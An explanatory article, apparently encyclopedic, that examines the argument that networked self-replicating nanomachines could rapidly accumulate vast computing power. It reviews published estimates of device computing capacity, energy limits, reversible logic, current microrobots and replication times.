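# Networked nanoscale machines and how fast their combined computing power could grow

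## The argument and the quantities it depends on

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines a few nanometres in size would put atoms and molecules into chosen positions. K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who did most to popularise the idea, argued in the 1980s that such machines could make computers smaller than a bacterium and could also copy themselves. Some writers on catastrophic risk have since combined these two claims about hypothetical machines. They argue that if a very small machine could both compute and turn common materials into copies of itself, a population starting from one machine might within days or weeks hold more computing power than the rest of the world.

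No single paper seems to make this argument from start to finish. Its parts lie scattered across work on molecular manufacturing, on self-replication and on the future of AI. Put together, they amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine about the size of a bacterium can contain a working computer.
2. Such a machine can build a copy of itself from common materials.
3. The copies can copy themselves in turn, so their number grows exponentially.
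4. The machines can communicate, and so can work on a shared task.
5. Their joint output can therefore become very large very soon.

The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true. It also requires that growth continue long enough to matter before materials, energy or heat stop it, and that the task be one that many weak processors can share. Whether the growth happens "very soon" depends on the doubling time. Exponential growth would take people by surprise if the population doubled every 15 minutes, but not if it doubled every two years.

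### Size, doubling and speed

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a thousand nanometres make a micrometre. The Foresight Institute's briefing document *Nanobots not needed* says a fingernail grows roughly one nanometre per second. According to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), an atom is about a ten-thousandth the size of a bacterium, and a bacterium about a ten-thousandth the size of a mosquito. Here, a *device* is one machine in the network, typically 0.1 to 1 micrometre across, on the scale of a bacterium, with parts a few nanometres in size. A *replicator* is a device or a factory that can build a working copy of itself.

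The *doubling time* is the time a population of replicators takes to double in number or mass. Drexler worked through an example in 1986, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints at length. He puts the parts of a replicator (several arms, a reader for the instruction tape, chemical processors, a simple computer) at less than 150 million atoms, then allows a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The original machine alone would build 36 copies in ten hours, but if the copies also build, the population doubles 36 times in that time and passes 68 billion.

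That population would still weigh about a milligram. Thirty more doublings, taking a little over eight hours, would bring it to about a tonne. The example shows how exponential growth can go unnoticed for most of its course, but it is not evidence that any machine can grow this fast. Drexler assumed the atom count and justified the placing speed by comparing it with fast enzymes, which process almost a million molecules per second. Nobody has measured either quantity on an artificial replicator.

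Computing is measured in operations, which are elementary steps such as adding two numbers. The *raw capacity* of a population of devices is the number of devices multiplied by the number of operations each can do per second. A billion devices that each do a million operations per second have a raw capacity of 10¹⁵ operations per second, though it could not necessarily all be used on one problem.

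### The formula

The premises translate into a short formula:

**usable capacity = starting number × 2^(time / doubling time) × operations per device × usable share**

The formula C = N₀ · 2^(t/T) · r · u holds only while the total power of the population, N₀ · 2^(t/T) · p, does not exceed a ceiling P.

- The starting number, N₀, is how many working replicators exist when growth begins.
- The time, t, is how long the growth has gone on.
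- The doubling time, T, is how long the population takes to double.
- The operations per device, r, are the computing steps that one device does in a second.
- The usable share, u, is the fraction of the raw capacity that one task can draw on.
- The power per device, p, is the energy that one device uses each second and gives off as heat.
- The ceiling, P, is the greatest total power that the population can release before its surroundings exceed a stated temperature.

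An error in the doubling time matters much more than an error in the other quantities. The starting number, the operations per device and the usable share are multipliers. If an estimate of r is a thousand times too high, ten more doublings make up the loss, which takes less than three hours at Drexler's doubling time of 1,000 seconds. But the doubling time is in the exponent, so raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 seconds cuts the population after ten hours from 68 billion to about 260,000.

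Near the ceiling, the order of importance reverses, and the energy used per operation matters more than copying speed. The surroundings can cool at most P / p devices, so usable capacity levels off at P × (r / p) × u, where r / p is the number of operations a device performs per joule. The starting number and the doubling time do not appear in this expression, though they determine when the population reaches the ceiling. A dispute about copying speed is therefore about how much warning there would be, and settling it may not change the estimate of the final amount of computing.

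The quantities also depend on each other. In Drexler's count, the simple computer accounts for about 100 million of the replicator's 150 million atoms. A better computer has more atoms, which take longer to place and so increase the doubling time. An estimate that combines a high r from one design with a low T from another describes a machine that nobody has designed.

### Where the argument came from

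The second premise is the oldest. In lectures of 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that moves about in a stockroom of spare parts, reads instructions from a tape, assembles a copy of itself, and then copies the tape into the new machine. It would need as few as eight kinds of part. Von Neumann found this mechanical version hard to analyse precisely and turned to a more abstract one, a pattern that reproduces itself on a grid of cells. His work showed that a machine can in principle copy itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), a study of robotic space probes, treats the existence of self-replicating machines as formally proven and their construction as a much harder problem, since a useful one would need considerable computing power and highly sophisticated manufacturing.

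Two recent designs by Ralph Lano, of the technical university in Nuremberg, develop von Neumann's scheme further on paper. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) splits it into 19 small machines that sort, recycle, copy, decode and build, most of them about 120 blocks in volume. Lano's stated aim is to show that the problem is tractable, and the paper does not present a working physical machine. *Self-Replicating Mechanical Universal Turing Machine* (2024) adds a computer made from the same blocks. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, given enough time and tape. In Lano's version, loose pieces enter at random and the machine tries each one against the tape. When a piece fits, the machine presses it into place, which writes a new symbol and a new internal state, and then shifts the tape. A larger version of Lano's building machine could also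 assemble this computer.

One set of mechanisms can therefore, in principle, both compute and copy itself, so the first two premises do not contradict each other. This does not show how fast such a system would be. A computer that has to wait for the right piece to arrive by chance could be universal and still be useless where speed matters.

In 1986 Drexler shrank the scheme to molecules, so that ordinary chemicals could supply the spare parts. In the foreword to his book, Marvin Minsky, the MIT pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote that people might one day assemble intelligent machines out of trillions of nanoscopic devices working in parallel. Minsky had in mind machines that people choose to build, not a population that spreads by itself.

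The idea for the network came from J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist at Rutgers University. In 1989 he coined the name *utility fog* for a mass of microscopic robots that would fill a room and imitate any object its occupants wanted. In *Utility fog*, Hall (1993) sets the size of each robot, or foglet, at 100 micrometres, at least a hundred times the width of a device as defined above. A foglet has twelve telescoping arms, which grip its neighbours and pass power and data to them. About 16 million foglets fit into a cubic inch. Hall assumes processors that run a billion instructions per second per cubic micrometre. If each foglet's processor occupied one cubic micrometre, a cubic inch of fog would have a raw capacity of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

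Foglets that imitate still air or the inside of a solid object are mostly idle, and Hall proposed using them as a computer. He acknowledged that a few nanowatts per processor would add up to a few kilowatts per cubic metre, which would require serious cooling. He also noted that information would travel through the fog at only about 50 metres per second if every foglet had to receive, store and forward each message, and he suggested optical links as a remedy.

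The most compact statement of the whole argument is an online reader's comment on *Total Nano Domination*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The essay discusses whether one group could use nanotechnology to outrun everybody else. The reader supposes a self-replicating "microbot" that has the computing power of a 2020 chip half its size, gets energy from sugar or oil, and turns soil into copies of itself. The reader infers that people could build mobile, modular supercomputers "of staggering ability" very quickly and at very low cost. On how much of that computing power would be usable, the reader points to existing research on spreading serial tasks over many processors, spurred by graphics chips and deep learning.

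Those two sentences contain most of the formula, but they give the doubling time only as "very quickly" and leave out waste heat and communication. The comparison with a 2020 chip also assumes more than it appears to. A space half the width of a bacterium can hold far too few 2020 transistors to make a processor, so the microbot must either be much larger than a bacterium, and need far more material for each copy, or have much better electronics than those of 2020. The reader guesses that atomically precise manufacturing would give smaller and more efficient components, but that guess is then a premise of the argument.

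### Three different machines

People often use the word "nanobots" for free-living replicators, factories that make computers, and clouds of linked devices without distinguishing among them. The formula applies differently to each.

The reader's microbot is a free-living replicator, meaning that it finds its own materials and energy in the environment. Every device therefore both copies itself and computes. Such a replicator needs almost complete *closure*, which is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can supply without outside industry. Drexler's best-known designs need less closure. His 1986 replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals. A later sketch, from his 1988 Stanford course, shows a two-armed assembler in a tube about 200 nanometres wide and 650 long. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts it at about a billion atoms and very roughly the mass of a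 very small bacterium. Neither design includes a way to extract materials from soil.

In the factory version, the computers are products and cannot copy anything. In Drexler's 1992 technical analysis, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises it, a solution of small organic molecules enters the factory at one end. Ten stages of progressively larger machines assemble progressively larger components, and a product of about a kilogram comes out after about an hour. These figures are calculated from a design. A factory that made only computers would produce about 24 kilograms of them a day, so the total would grow linearly. Growth is exponential only if factories also make factories, in which case T is the factories' doubling time.

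Proponents of molecular manufacturing have largely moved to this factory-based version. Drexler came to regard self-replicating assemblers as needlessly complex and inefficient, and the Foresight Institute document adds that credible researchers do not envisage nanobots that feed or reproduce themselves. The change matters less for the growth of computing than for the fear of machines that eat the biosphere. A factory can use prepared feedstock, a power line and a cooling system, so the individual device no longer has to meet several of the harder requirements. However, the factory depends on someone to supply all three, and that supplier can stop.

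The foglets that make up utility fog are too large to handle single atoms, and Hall states that they cannot reproduce. A separate "Fog machine", perhaps the size of a breadbox, makes them. His paper therefore supports the fourth premise but not the second. A self-copying cloud that works as one computer would combine Hall's network with a replicator, which he deliberately left out because the ability to manipulate atoms would have made the foglet enormously more complicated.

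Nobody has built any of these kinds of machine. Laboratories make very small robots, but *Technology Roadmap of Micro/Nanorobots* (2025) reports that equipment outside the robot controls movement and assembly in most of them. According to the 2026 review *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, most microrobotic systems still depend on external power and supervision, and standard batteries are hard to shrink to micrometre dimensions.

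The laboratory work closest to the argument is *Computing exponentially faster* (Currin, Korovin and colleagues, 2016), which presents a design for a computer whose processors are strands of DNA rather than robots. Each strand records one state of a computation. Where more than one rule could apply next, the reactions copy the strand and follow every path at once, so the number of processors can grow exponentially as the computation proceeds. The paper projects that a desktop machine could perform about 10²⁰ operations per second, a thousand times as many as the fastest supercomputer of the day. It also projects about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, which implies that the machine would use about five watts.

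In the test tube, the team carried out only the separate edits, such as recognising, swapping, inserting and deleting symbols, that a full computation would string together. The strands are also far from closure, since chemists must supply the enzymes and the short DNA pieces that start each round of copying. Even so, Currin and colleagues reach a conclusion close to that of the nanotechnology writers. They compare such a computation to an explosion and expect it to run out of space before it runs out of time. They estimate that the Earth has about 10⁴⁹ atoms. A billion-atom replicator would use up that many in 133 doublings, which would take about 37 hours at Drexler's assumed copying time.

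## How much computing one small device could do

The operations per device, r in the formula, are limited by how many logic elements fit inside the device and how much power is available to run them. In theory, a cubic micrometre has room for about 15 processors, each ten times as fast as a 1998 desktop computer. Power is a much tighter limit than space and reduces the estimate of r by a factor of thousands.

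### Logic from sliding rods

Logic gates are the components of a computer that turn input bits, each a 0 or a 1, into output bits. Ordinary chips use gates made of transistors, which switch electric currents. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler worked out how to build gates from solid moving parts, a subject he had covered in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991).

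The basic part is a rod about a nanometre wide with a knob on it. In the mechanism Freitas (1999) describes in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a second knobbed rod crosses the first at right angles. When the first rod is in one position, its knob blocks the second rod's knob. When it is in the other, the second rod can slide past. A clock mechanism pulls on the second rod, and whether that rod moves gives the output bit. By choosing where the knobs sit, a designer can make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic function.

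Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field, lists Drexler's performance calculations. A gate would occupy about ten cubic nanometres, switch in about 0.1 nanoseconds and lose less than 10⁻²¹ joules as heat. A computer made of such gates would perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. A compact machine with many processors would reach 10²¹ instructions per second, which at that efficiency would use 100,000 watts. Drexler calculated that a cooling system could remove that much heat from a cubic centimetre at 300 kelvin (about 27°C).

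Drexler's benchmark processor has a million gates, 100,000 rods and 10,000 registers, which hold bits from one clock cycle to the next. It would fit into a cube 400 nanometres wide, have a mass of about 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, and perform about a billion operations per second on 60 nanowatts. A solid centimetre cube of these processors would release about a million watts of heat, ten times what the cooling system could carry away, so the compact machine could not consist entirely of processors running at full speed.

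Much smaller computers are possible in the same scheme. Freitas considers one with 2,000 gates, comparable to the Intel 4004, a 1971 calculator chip with 2,300 transistors. The logic in Freitas's design would fit into a cube about 33 nanometres wide. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives a total of about 400,000 cubic nanometres (0.0004 cubic micrometres) and 70 million atoms once a kilobyte of memory and supporting structure are included. That is close to the 100 million atoms Drexler had allowed for his replicator's computer in 1986.

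All these numbers come from calculation, since nobody has built a rod-logic computer. They are also for rods, which are slower than electronics might be. Mechanical signals cannot travel faster than sound in the material, which is about 17 kilometres per second in diamond according to *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999). Freitas expects that electronic devices could switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster. The main attraction of rods is that they are easier to understand and model.

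### The Landauer limit and how a gate can lie below it

Erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, so Drexler's figure for heat looks too low at first. His register shows where the minimum comes from. A barrier divides a small chamber into two halves. A ball sits in one half, and its position represents a 0 or a 1. To reset the register, the mechanism lowers the barrier so the ball can move freely through the whole chamber. A rod then pushes the ball into the half that stands for 0.

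A single ball jostled by heat behaves like a gas of one molecule. In a volume V at temperature T it exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work needed to squeeze it slowly from the full volume V₀ into half of it is therefore

**W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V₀/2 to V₀, = kT ln 2**

At 300 kelvin this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The ball is no hotter afterwards, so all the work leaves as heat. The same minimum applies to any one-bit register, because a reset takes it from two possible states to one. That lowers the register's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. This minimum heat is called the *Landauer limit*. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018)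 reports that experiments have confirmed the prediction.

Drexler's upper bound on the energy a gate loses, 10⁻²¹ joules, is about a third of the Landauer limit. The loss Freitas reports for the benchmark processor, 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per gate per cycle, is less than 1/200 of the limit. Neither figure breaks a law of physics, because the limit applies to erasing a bit, and a gate can work without erasing anything. If a rod slides forward, compresses a spring and later slides back the same way, the spring returns most of the energy. The inputs must still be in place when the rod slides back. If the machine discards them first, it erases information and must lose at least the Landauer limit's worth of energy for each bit erased.

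Computing that avoids erasure in this way is called *reversible computing*, and the benchmark processor depends on it. If each of its million gates erased one bit per cycle, the processor would release at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per cycle, about 50 times the 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules that the design allows. The registers do erase bits, and if all 10,000 reset once per cycle, they would produce about half of the processor's heat. A more efficient version would therefore have to erase less often as well as reduce friction.

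### What reversible computing costs

The most direct drawback is low speed, because friction in a molecular joint grows in proportion to how fast the joint turns. Merkle and colleagues therefore find that, for a given movement, the energy lost multiplied by the time taken is constant, at about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds for one logic operation in their design. An operation that takes ten times as long loses a tenth of the energy. The device then uses a hundredth of the power, because it also performs a tenth as many operations per second. A population of devices limited by heat could in principle do more computing with many slow devices than with a few fast ones, if the task suits slow processors.

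Reversible computing also takes more memory or more steps, because a program can't simply overwrite intermediate results it no longer needs. It must either keep them or run part of the computation backwards to clear them. Sandberg points out that error correction and perception still set a limit, since a machine that keeps correcting errors and taking in new data must eventually erase data to make room. Freitas reports Ralph Merkle's estimate that nearly reversible operation, with a slower clock, could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold.

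The design by Merkle and colleagues replaces sliding rods with stiff links and rotary joints. Its central part is a *lock*, two hinged parallelograms joined by a connecting link. Either parallelogram can lean to the right, but when one does, the connecting link changes angle and holds the other still. A second part, the *balance*, works like a pair of scales. Pushing on its middle moves whichever end is free, so the locks determine which way the push travels. Locks and balances can be combined to make every standard logic gate, as well as memory.

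They can also make a Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. One input determines whether the other two swap. Because the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs, the gate loses no information, and running the clock backwards returns the machine to its earlier state.

Merkle and colleagues worked out the structure of a molecular lock atom by atom. It has 120,695 atoms, measures about 27 × 32 × 7 nanometres, and is several hundred times larger than one of Drexler's gates. At 100 million movements per second, friction would dissipate roughly 2 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per movement, about a hundred thousand times less than the Landauer limit. They count a balance with two locks as equal to two transistors. On that count, the locks for a processor like the Intel 4004 would fill less than 2 percent of a cubic micrometre, not counting the links that connect them. With ordinary micromachining,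 the same number of transistor equivalents would need a silicon chip 2.8 centimetres square.

Besides losing energy to friction, a machine can lose the energy of its moving parts when they stop. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, object that mechanical designs have heavy parts that constantly start and stop. At practical speeds, these parts carry far more energy of motion than kT, and whatever the machine fails to recover becomes heat. Springs recover only part of it. The vibrating probes of atomic force microscopes are built to lose little energy, but they still lose between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of it per radian of oscillation in a very good vacuum, and about a hundredth in air at much lower frequencies.

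The objection can be tested on the lock, because Merkle and colleagues give the mass and speed of its moving parts. Half the structure moves at up to 6.3 metres per second, which gives it about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, six times the Landauer limit. To keep losses near the friction figure, the clock would have to recover all but about a millionth of that energy. If it recovered energy as well as the best microscope probes do, the lock would lose about 10⁻²³ joules per full cycle, some 500 times the friction figure but still a few hundred times less than the Landauer limit. At a gigahertz, where the kinetic energy is a hundred times greater, the loss would come close to the limit. Seet and colleagues expect real gates to recover less than the probes do. Their objection therefore does not rule out reversible mechanical logic at moderate speeds, but it removes much of the advantage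 that friction alone would suggest.

Their own remedy is to make the gates so light that they never carry much more energy than random thermal motion gives them. They simulated such a NAND gate, made of bead-like groups of atoms, at clock speeds up to 2.87 gigahertz, and then combined several into a half-adder, a circuit that adds two bits. The half-adder came close to the thermodynamic limit and made few errors. Directly connected gates made too many errors, so the circuit needed signal boosters and several separate outside controls. Rotating electric fields drove it, and the team did not count the energy needed to produce those fields, reasoning that many circuits could share them. Chemists cannot yet make such gates efficiently.

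Drexler's figure of 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt therefore comes from a detailed calculation that has not been checked by experiment on a whole machine. According to Open Philanthropy, a report by the US National Academy of Sciences did not identify specific flaws in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds and energy efficiencies such systems would eventually reach. Whether anyone can make the diamond-like parts is a separate problem.

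### A reference device of one cubic micrometre

This section uses a reference device to make assumptions easier to compare. The device occupies one cubic micrometre, has a mass of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, somewhat less than the same volume of solid diamond, and receives 23 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) of power.

The power figure comes from Freitas, who used the biological rule that animals' energy use rises roughly with the three-quarter power of their mass. If a 70-kilogram person uses 100 watts, the rule becomes P = 4.13 × m^(3/4), with P in watts and m in kilograms. A cubic micrometre of water has a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, for which the rule gives 23 picowatts. For the reference device, which has a greater mass, it gives about 53 picowatts. Freitas calls this a crude first estimate. It extends a pattern among living things across 17 orders of magnitude in mass to machines that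 need not follow it, so the roughly twofold difference between the two figures hardly matters.

Drexler's figure of 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt equals 10,000 per second per picowatt. The reference device could therefore perform about **230,000 instructions per second** if all its power went to computing. About 15 of Drexler's benchmark processors would fit inside the device, but running just one at full speed would take 60 nanowatts, about 2,600 times the device's entire power supply.

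Many published estimates cover how much computing hardware fits into a given volume, but not whether the device can power it. For utility fog, Hall assumed a billion instructions per second per cubic micrometre, which would take 100 nanowatts at Drexler's efficiency. The medical nanorobots in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* each have a processor of 0.01 cubic micrometres that performs about 100 million arithmetic operations per second. At the same efficiency, this processor would need about 10 nanowatts, over 400 times the reference device's power supply.

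The power supply could be larger. Freitas sets an upper limit of about 1,000 picowatts for a device of this size, based mainly on how much heat can safely cross its surface inside a human body. He notes that a device powered by glucose would face a similar limit, because blood can deliver oxygen to it only at a limited rate. A device outside the body with a better energy source could exceed both limits, but each device would give off more heat.

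Estimating from the efficiency of commercial electronics gives a very different answer. An AI chip of 2026 performs about 10¹² operations per second per watt, and at that efficiency the reference device would perform 23 operations per second. The comparison is loose, because an operation on an AI chip is usually a simple multiplication or addition of low-precision numbers, whereas an instruction may do more. Even if the chip figure is off by a factor of several, the two estimates would still differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

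| Assumption | Power | Instructions or operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's efficiency | 23 pW | 230,000 | Calculated from a design |
| Drexler's efficiency, Freitas's upper limit for power | 1,000 pW | 10 million | Calculated from a design |
| Hundredfold saving from nearly reversible logic | 23 pW | 23 million | Assumed improvement on a design |
| Million-gate processor, each gate erasing one bit per cycle | 23 pW | At most 8,000 | Landauer limit |
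| Efficiency of a 2026 AI chip | 23 pW | 23 | Round figure for full-size chips |

Even the figure of 23 overstates what present-day electronics could do, because a full-size chip would lose efficiency if it shrank to a micrometre. *Conceptual Design of a Nano-Networking Device* allows about 5,000 square nanometres for each transistor. At that size, about 200 fit on a square micrometre, less than a tenth of the number in the Intel 4004. Transistors also leak current when idle, and in a very small device the leakage can exceed the power supply.

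A rate of 230,000 instructions per second is enough for simple control, but not much more. *Stress-Based Navigation for Microscopic Robots in Viscous Fluids* (2018) estimates the computing power a swimming robot would need to navigate by sensing fluid forces on its surface. With about 30 sensors read every hundredth of a second, the robot would have to do a few thousand calculations per reading, or somewhat under a million per second. The reference device would use most or all of its computing power to steer this way.

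A replicator has the same problem while copying itself. Drexler's 1986 example places a million atoms per second, so a machine running 230,000 instructions per second would have less than one instruction for every four atoms. It would need simple, repetitive movements that require little computing, and it would have little capacity left for a shared task until the copy was finished. Its arms and pumps would also draw on the same 23 picowatts. The r in the formula should include only the computing capacity left after these duties, which could be close to zero during fast growth.

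### The smallest programmable robots built so far

The closest existing machine to the reference device is a swimming robot about the size of a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism. Teams at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan described it in *Science Robotics* in December 2025. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives its size as about 200 × 300 × 50 micrometres. Earlier robots with onboard sensing, programmable computing and movement control were at least a millimetre across.

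The robot in *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) runs on a total of about 100 nanowatts, which its solar cells generate from the light of an LED. It uses about 60 of those nanowatts to swim, which it does without moving parts. Its platinum electrodes drive a current through the surrounding liquid, and the ions drag the water along. *Electrokinetic propulsion for electronically integrated microscopic robots* (Hanson, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) had demonstrated this method without an onboard processor. Lassiter and colleagues measured typical speeds of 3 to 5 micrometres per second.

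The processor can add, subtract, compare values and jump to another part of its program. It has room for 32 instructions of 11 bits each, plus 16 bytes of data and four one-byte registers, about 500 bits in all. To make such a short program useful, the designers packed whole actions into single instructions, such as measuring the temperature or moving for a set number of cycles.

A second LED sends programs as flashes of light. Each transmission begins with a passcode so stray changes in brightness do not overwrite the memory. One passcode addresses all robots and another addresses only a particular type, which let the team give two robots different routes. Once the program is in memory, the robot follows it without further instructions.

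The robot reports temperatures by moving. It measures the temperature, encodes the reading as a series of bits and switches its electrodes back and forth to match. Researchers watch the resulting wiggles through a microscope and decode them. In a bath of cold liquid that slowly warmed to room temperature, the robot's readings agreed with those of an ordinary thermometer probe, and its sensor could resolve differences of 0.2 °C. In another test, the robot turned on the spot until its surroundings cooled, then swam in arcs until it found a warmer place.

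This robot has a volume of about three million cubic micrometres, some three million times that of the reference device. It also has far less power for its size. Its 100 nanowatts come to about 0.03 picowatts per cubic micrometre, several hundred times less than the 23 picowatts that Freitas's rule allows.

Shrinking the circuits further would not necessarily close the gap. Lassiter and colleagues chose an older manufacturing process because its larger transistors leak less. They report that the processor's leakage, which is greater than the power it uses for switching, can be kept below 15 nanowatts. That limit is remarkably low for a complete processor, but it is about 650 times the reference device's whole power supply. They estimate that a newer process might increase the memory nearly a hundredfold, provided that it did not raise the leakage again.

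Mechanical parts exist at much smaller scales, but nobody has made a computer from them. Freitas describes a latch about 50 nanometres in size that researchers built in 1996 and moved with the tip of an atomic force microscope. The builders noted that it resembled one of Drexler's gates. More recently, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Material Logic* project made logic gates from flexible plastic linkages, and the 3D-printed versions behaved as its computer model had predicted. These results show that a mechanical switch can work at nearly the right size and that flexing parts can perform logic, but nobody has combined the two in a processor.

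The microrobots do not copy themselves either. A commercial chip foundry makes the circuits, and researchers then thin the chips, add the electrodes and etch the robots free. More than half of the robots usually survive this process. The team estimates that mass production could cut the cost to about a cent each. The robots contribute nothing to their own manufacture, so they have zero closure, in the terms used for replicators. Their number grows only as fast as the foundry can make the circuits.

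## How quickly devices could copy themselves

A machine that builds atom by atom needs time in proportion to the number of atoms it has to place. The simplest estimate of the doubling time, T in the formula, is therefore:

**copying time = atoms in the device ÷ (number of arms × atoms each arm places per second)**

Estimated copying times for published designs range from two milliseconds to 12 days. The designs differ much more in how fast they place atoms than in how many atoms they contain, and nobody has measured the placing rate on a working assembler.

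### From atoms to seconds

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimates that a replicator feeding on living matter would need at least roughly 100 seconds to copy itself. The device has two of Drexler's robot arms and a simple computer, and Freitas estimates that it needs at least about 70 million atoms. If the tip of an arm moves at one centimetre per second and travels through an arc of 10 nanometres for each placement, the arm can make a million placements per second. At one atom per placement, two arms working without a break would finish placing the atoms in 35 seconds, which leaves about a minute of the 100 seconds for everything else.

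If the arms moved a hundred times faster, the copying time would fall to about one second, but Freitas considers this probably unachievable. Energy losses rise steeply with speed, so the device would run hot, and hot parts shake more and fail sooner. In his example, a 10-nanometre force sensor measuring a force of 10 piconewtons has a 0.2 percent chance of a wrong reading at 300 kelvin, 3 percent at 500 kelvin and 16 percent at 1,000 kelvin.

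A factory can also copy itself if its products include all its own parts. Freitas cites Drexler's calculation that a molecular factory with several stages could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. The one-kilogram factory described earlier would need about an hour, though both figures go back to Drexler.

Freitas and Merkle describe a similar factory. Its first machines join blocks a nanometre wide in 100 nanoseconds, and each of 30 stages doubles the width of the product. An object twice as wide takes twice as long to move into place, so the last stage takes about 100 seconds to assemble a product one metre wide. The smaller stages work in parallel and keep up, so the factory produces a finished cubic metre every 100 seconds. The factory occupies about 16 cubic metres, so it could make a second factory in about 1,600 seconds. It is much larger than a bacterium but could copy itself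 almost as fast, because a huge number of tiny machines do most of the work at the same time.

Hall, who devised utility fog, compares a very simple self-copying device with a very complex one. The simple device is a single arm of about 10 million atoms that follows instructions broadcast from outside. It makes a million small steps per second and needs 10,000 steps to place each atom, so it places 100 atoms per second and takes about 28 hours to copy itself. The complex device consists of about 100 assembly lines and has two trillion atoms. It places 10¹⁵ atoms per second, so it can copy itself in two milliseconds.

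Hall also points out that adding arms does not by itself speed up copying, because a replicator with twice as many arms and twice as many atoms takes just as long to copy itself. Specialised machinery shortens the time because it is simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm.

| Design | Atoms | Atoms placed per second | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's complex system | 2 trillion | 10¹⁵ | 2 milliseconds |
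| Freitas's two-armed replicator | 70 million | 2 million | 35 seconds (he allows 100) |
| Drexler's 1986 replicator | 1 billion | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| Hall's simple system | 10 million | 100 | 28 hours |
| Merkle's cased assembler | 1 billion | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| Merkle–Freitas assembler | 204 million | about 200 | 12 days |

The last two designs in the table are slow because they include a way to get instructions to the arms. Both run on pressure pulses sent through the surrounding liquid. According to Freitas and Merkle, Merkle's assembler would receive ten million pulses per second and need about 1,000 of them to add one atom. The assembler they later designed together would take a million seconds per copy.

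The Merkle–Freitas machine builds itself from acetylene, and Freitas and Merkle calculate that a molecule of acetylene needs only 92 nanoseconds to bind at the entrance. At that rate the machine could take in enough for a copy in under a minute, so the supply of raw material would not limit its speed. Its designers aimed for simplicity, so the design does not rule out faster placement. But Freitas's 100-second figure depends on the top speed of an arm, and the two designs with a worked-out control system are 100 and 5,000 times slower than that.

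### Continuous and discrete replication

In *discrete replication*, a copy starts work only when it is complete, and the population doubles once per copying time. The population grows faster in *continuous replication*, where each part of a copy starts work as soon as that part is finished.

Freitas and Merkle derive the difference by dividing the copying time into k equal steps. Suppose k is 2. Halfway through, half of the copy goes to work, and by the end it has built a quarter of a machine of its own. The total is then 2.25 machines instead of 2. With three steps it is 2.37, and with four 2.44. As the steps get shorter, the total approaches a limit:

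**(1 + 1/k)^k → e ≈ 2.718**

Continuous copying works like compound interest. If a bank pays 100 percent a year, a deposit doubles in a year when the interest is added once, at the end, and grows by a factor of e when it is added continuously. A population of devices that grows continuously therefore doubles in ln 2, or about 69 percent, of the time a device takes to copy itself.

Freitas calculates that replicators could convert the whole biosphere in 76 copying times, a figure that assumes continuous replication. He starts from one device of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and stops when its descendants have as much mass as all the carbon in living things, about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. The total mass grows by a factor of 7 × 10³², whose natural logarithm is about 76. Discrete replication would need about 109 doublings to grow as much. With a copying time of 100 seconds, continuous replication would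 take 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours, and discrete replication would take about three hours. Freitas expects that discrete replication would usually be the practical choice because it keeps the machine simpler.

Both estimates leave out heat and scarce elements and assume that the replicators start out evenly spread over the Earth. Freitas estimates that wind would take about a month to spread them worldwide from a single release site. A population that can feed only at its outer edge may grow polynomially, which is much slower than exponential growth.

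### How living things compare

The fastest known replicators in nature are bacteria that divide every 15 to 20 minutes, so an object the size of a device can copy itself about as fast as Drexler assumed in 1986. However, Freitas notes that these bacteria can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. They are not evidence that a machine could copy itself in 100 seconds, or from whatever material it landed on.

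Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some built and some only proposed. The trend line is

**t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)**

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. Because of the fourth root, a replicator with a ten-thousandth of the mass copies itself ten times as fast. The line gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and about 11 minutes for Freitas's replicator, over six times as long as he assumed. It is only a rough guide, though. For an animal of 70 kilograms it gives about 19 months, and humans take more than ten times as long to have children.

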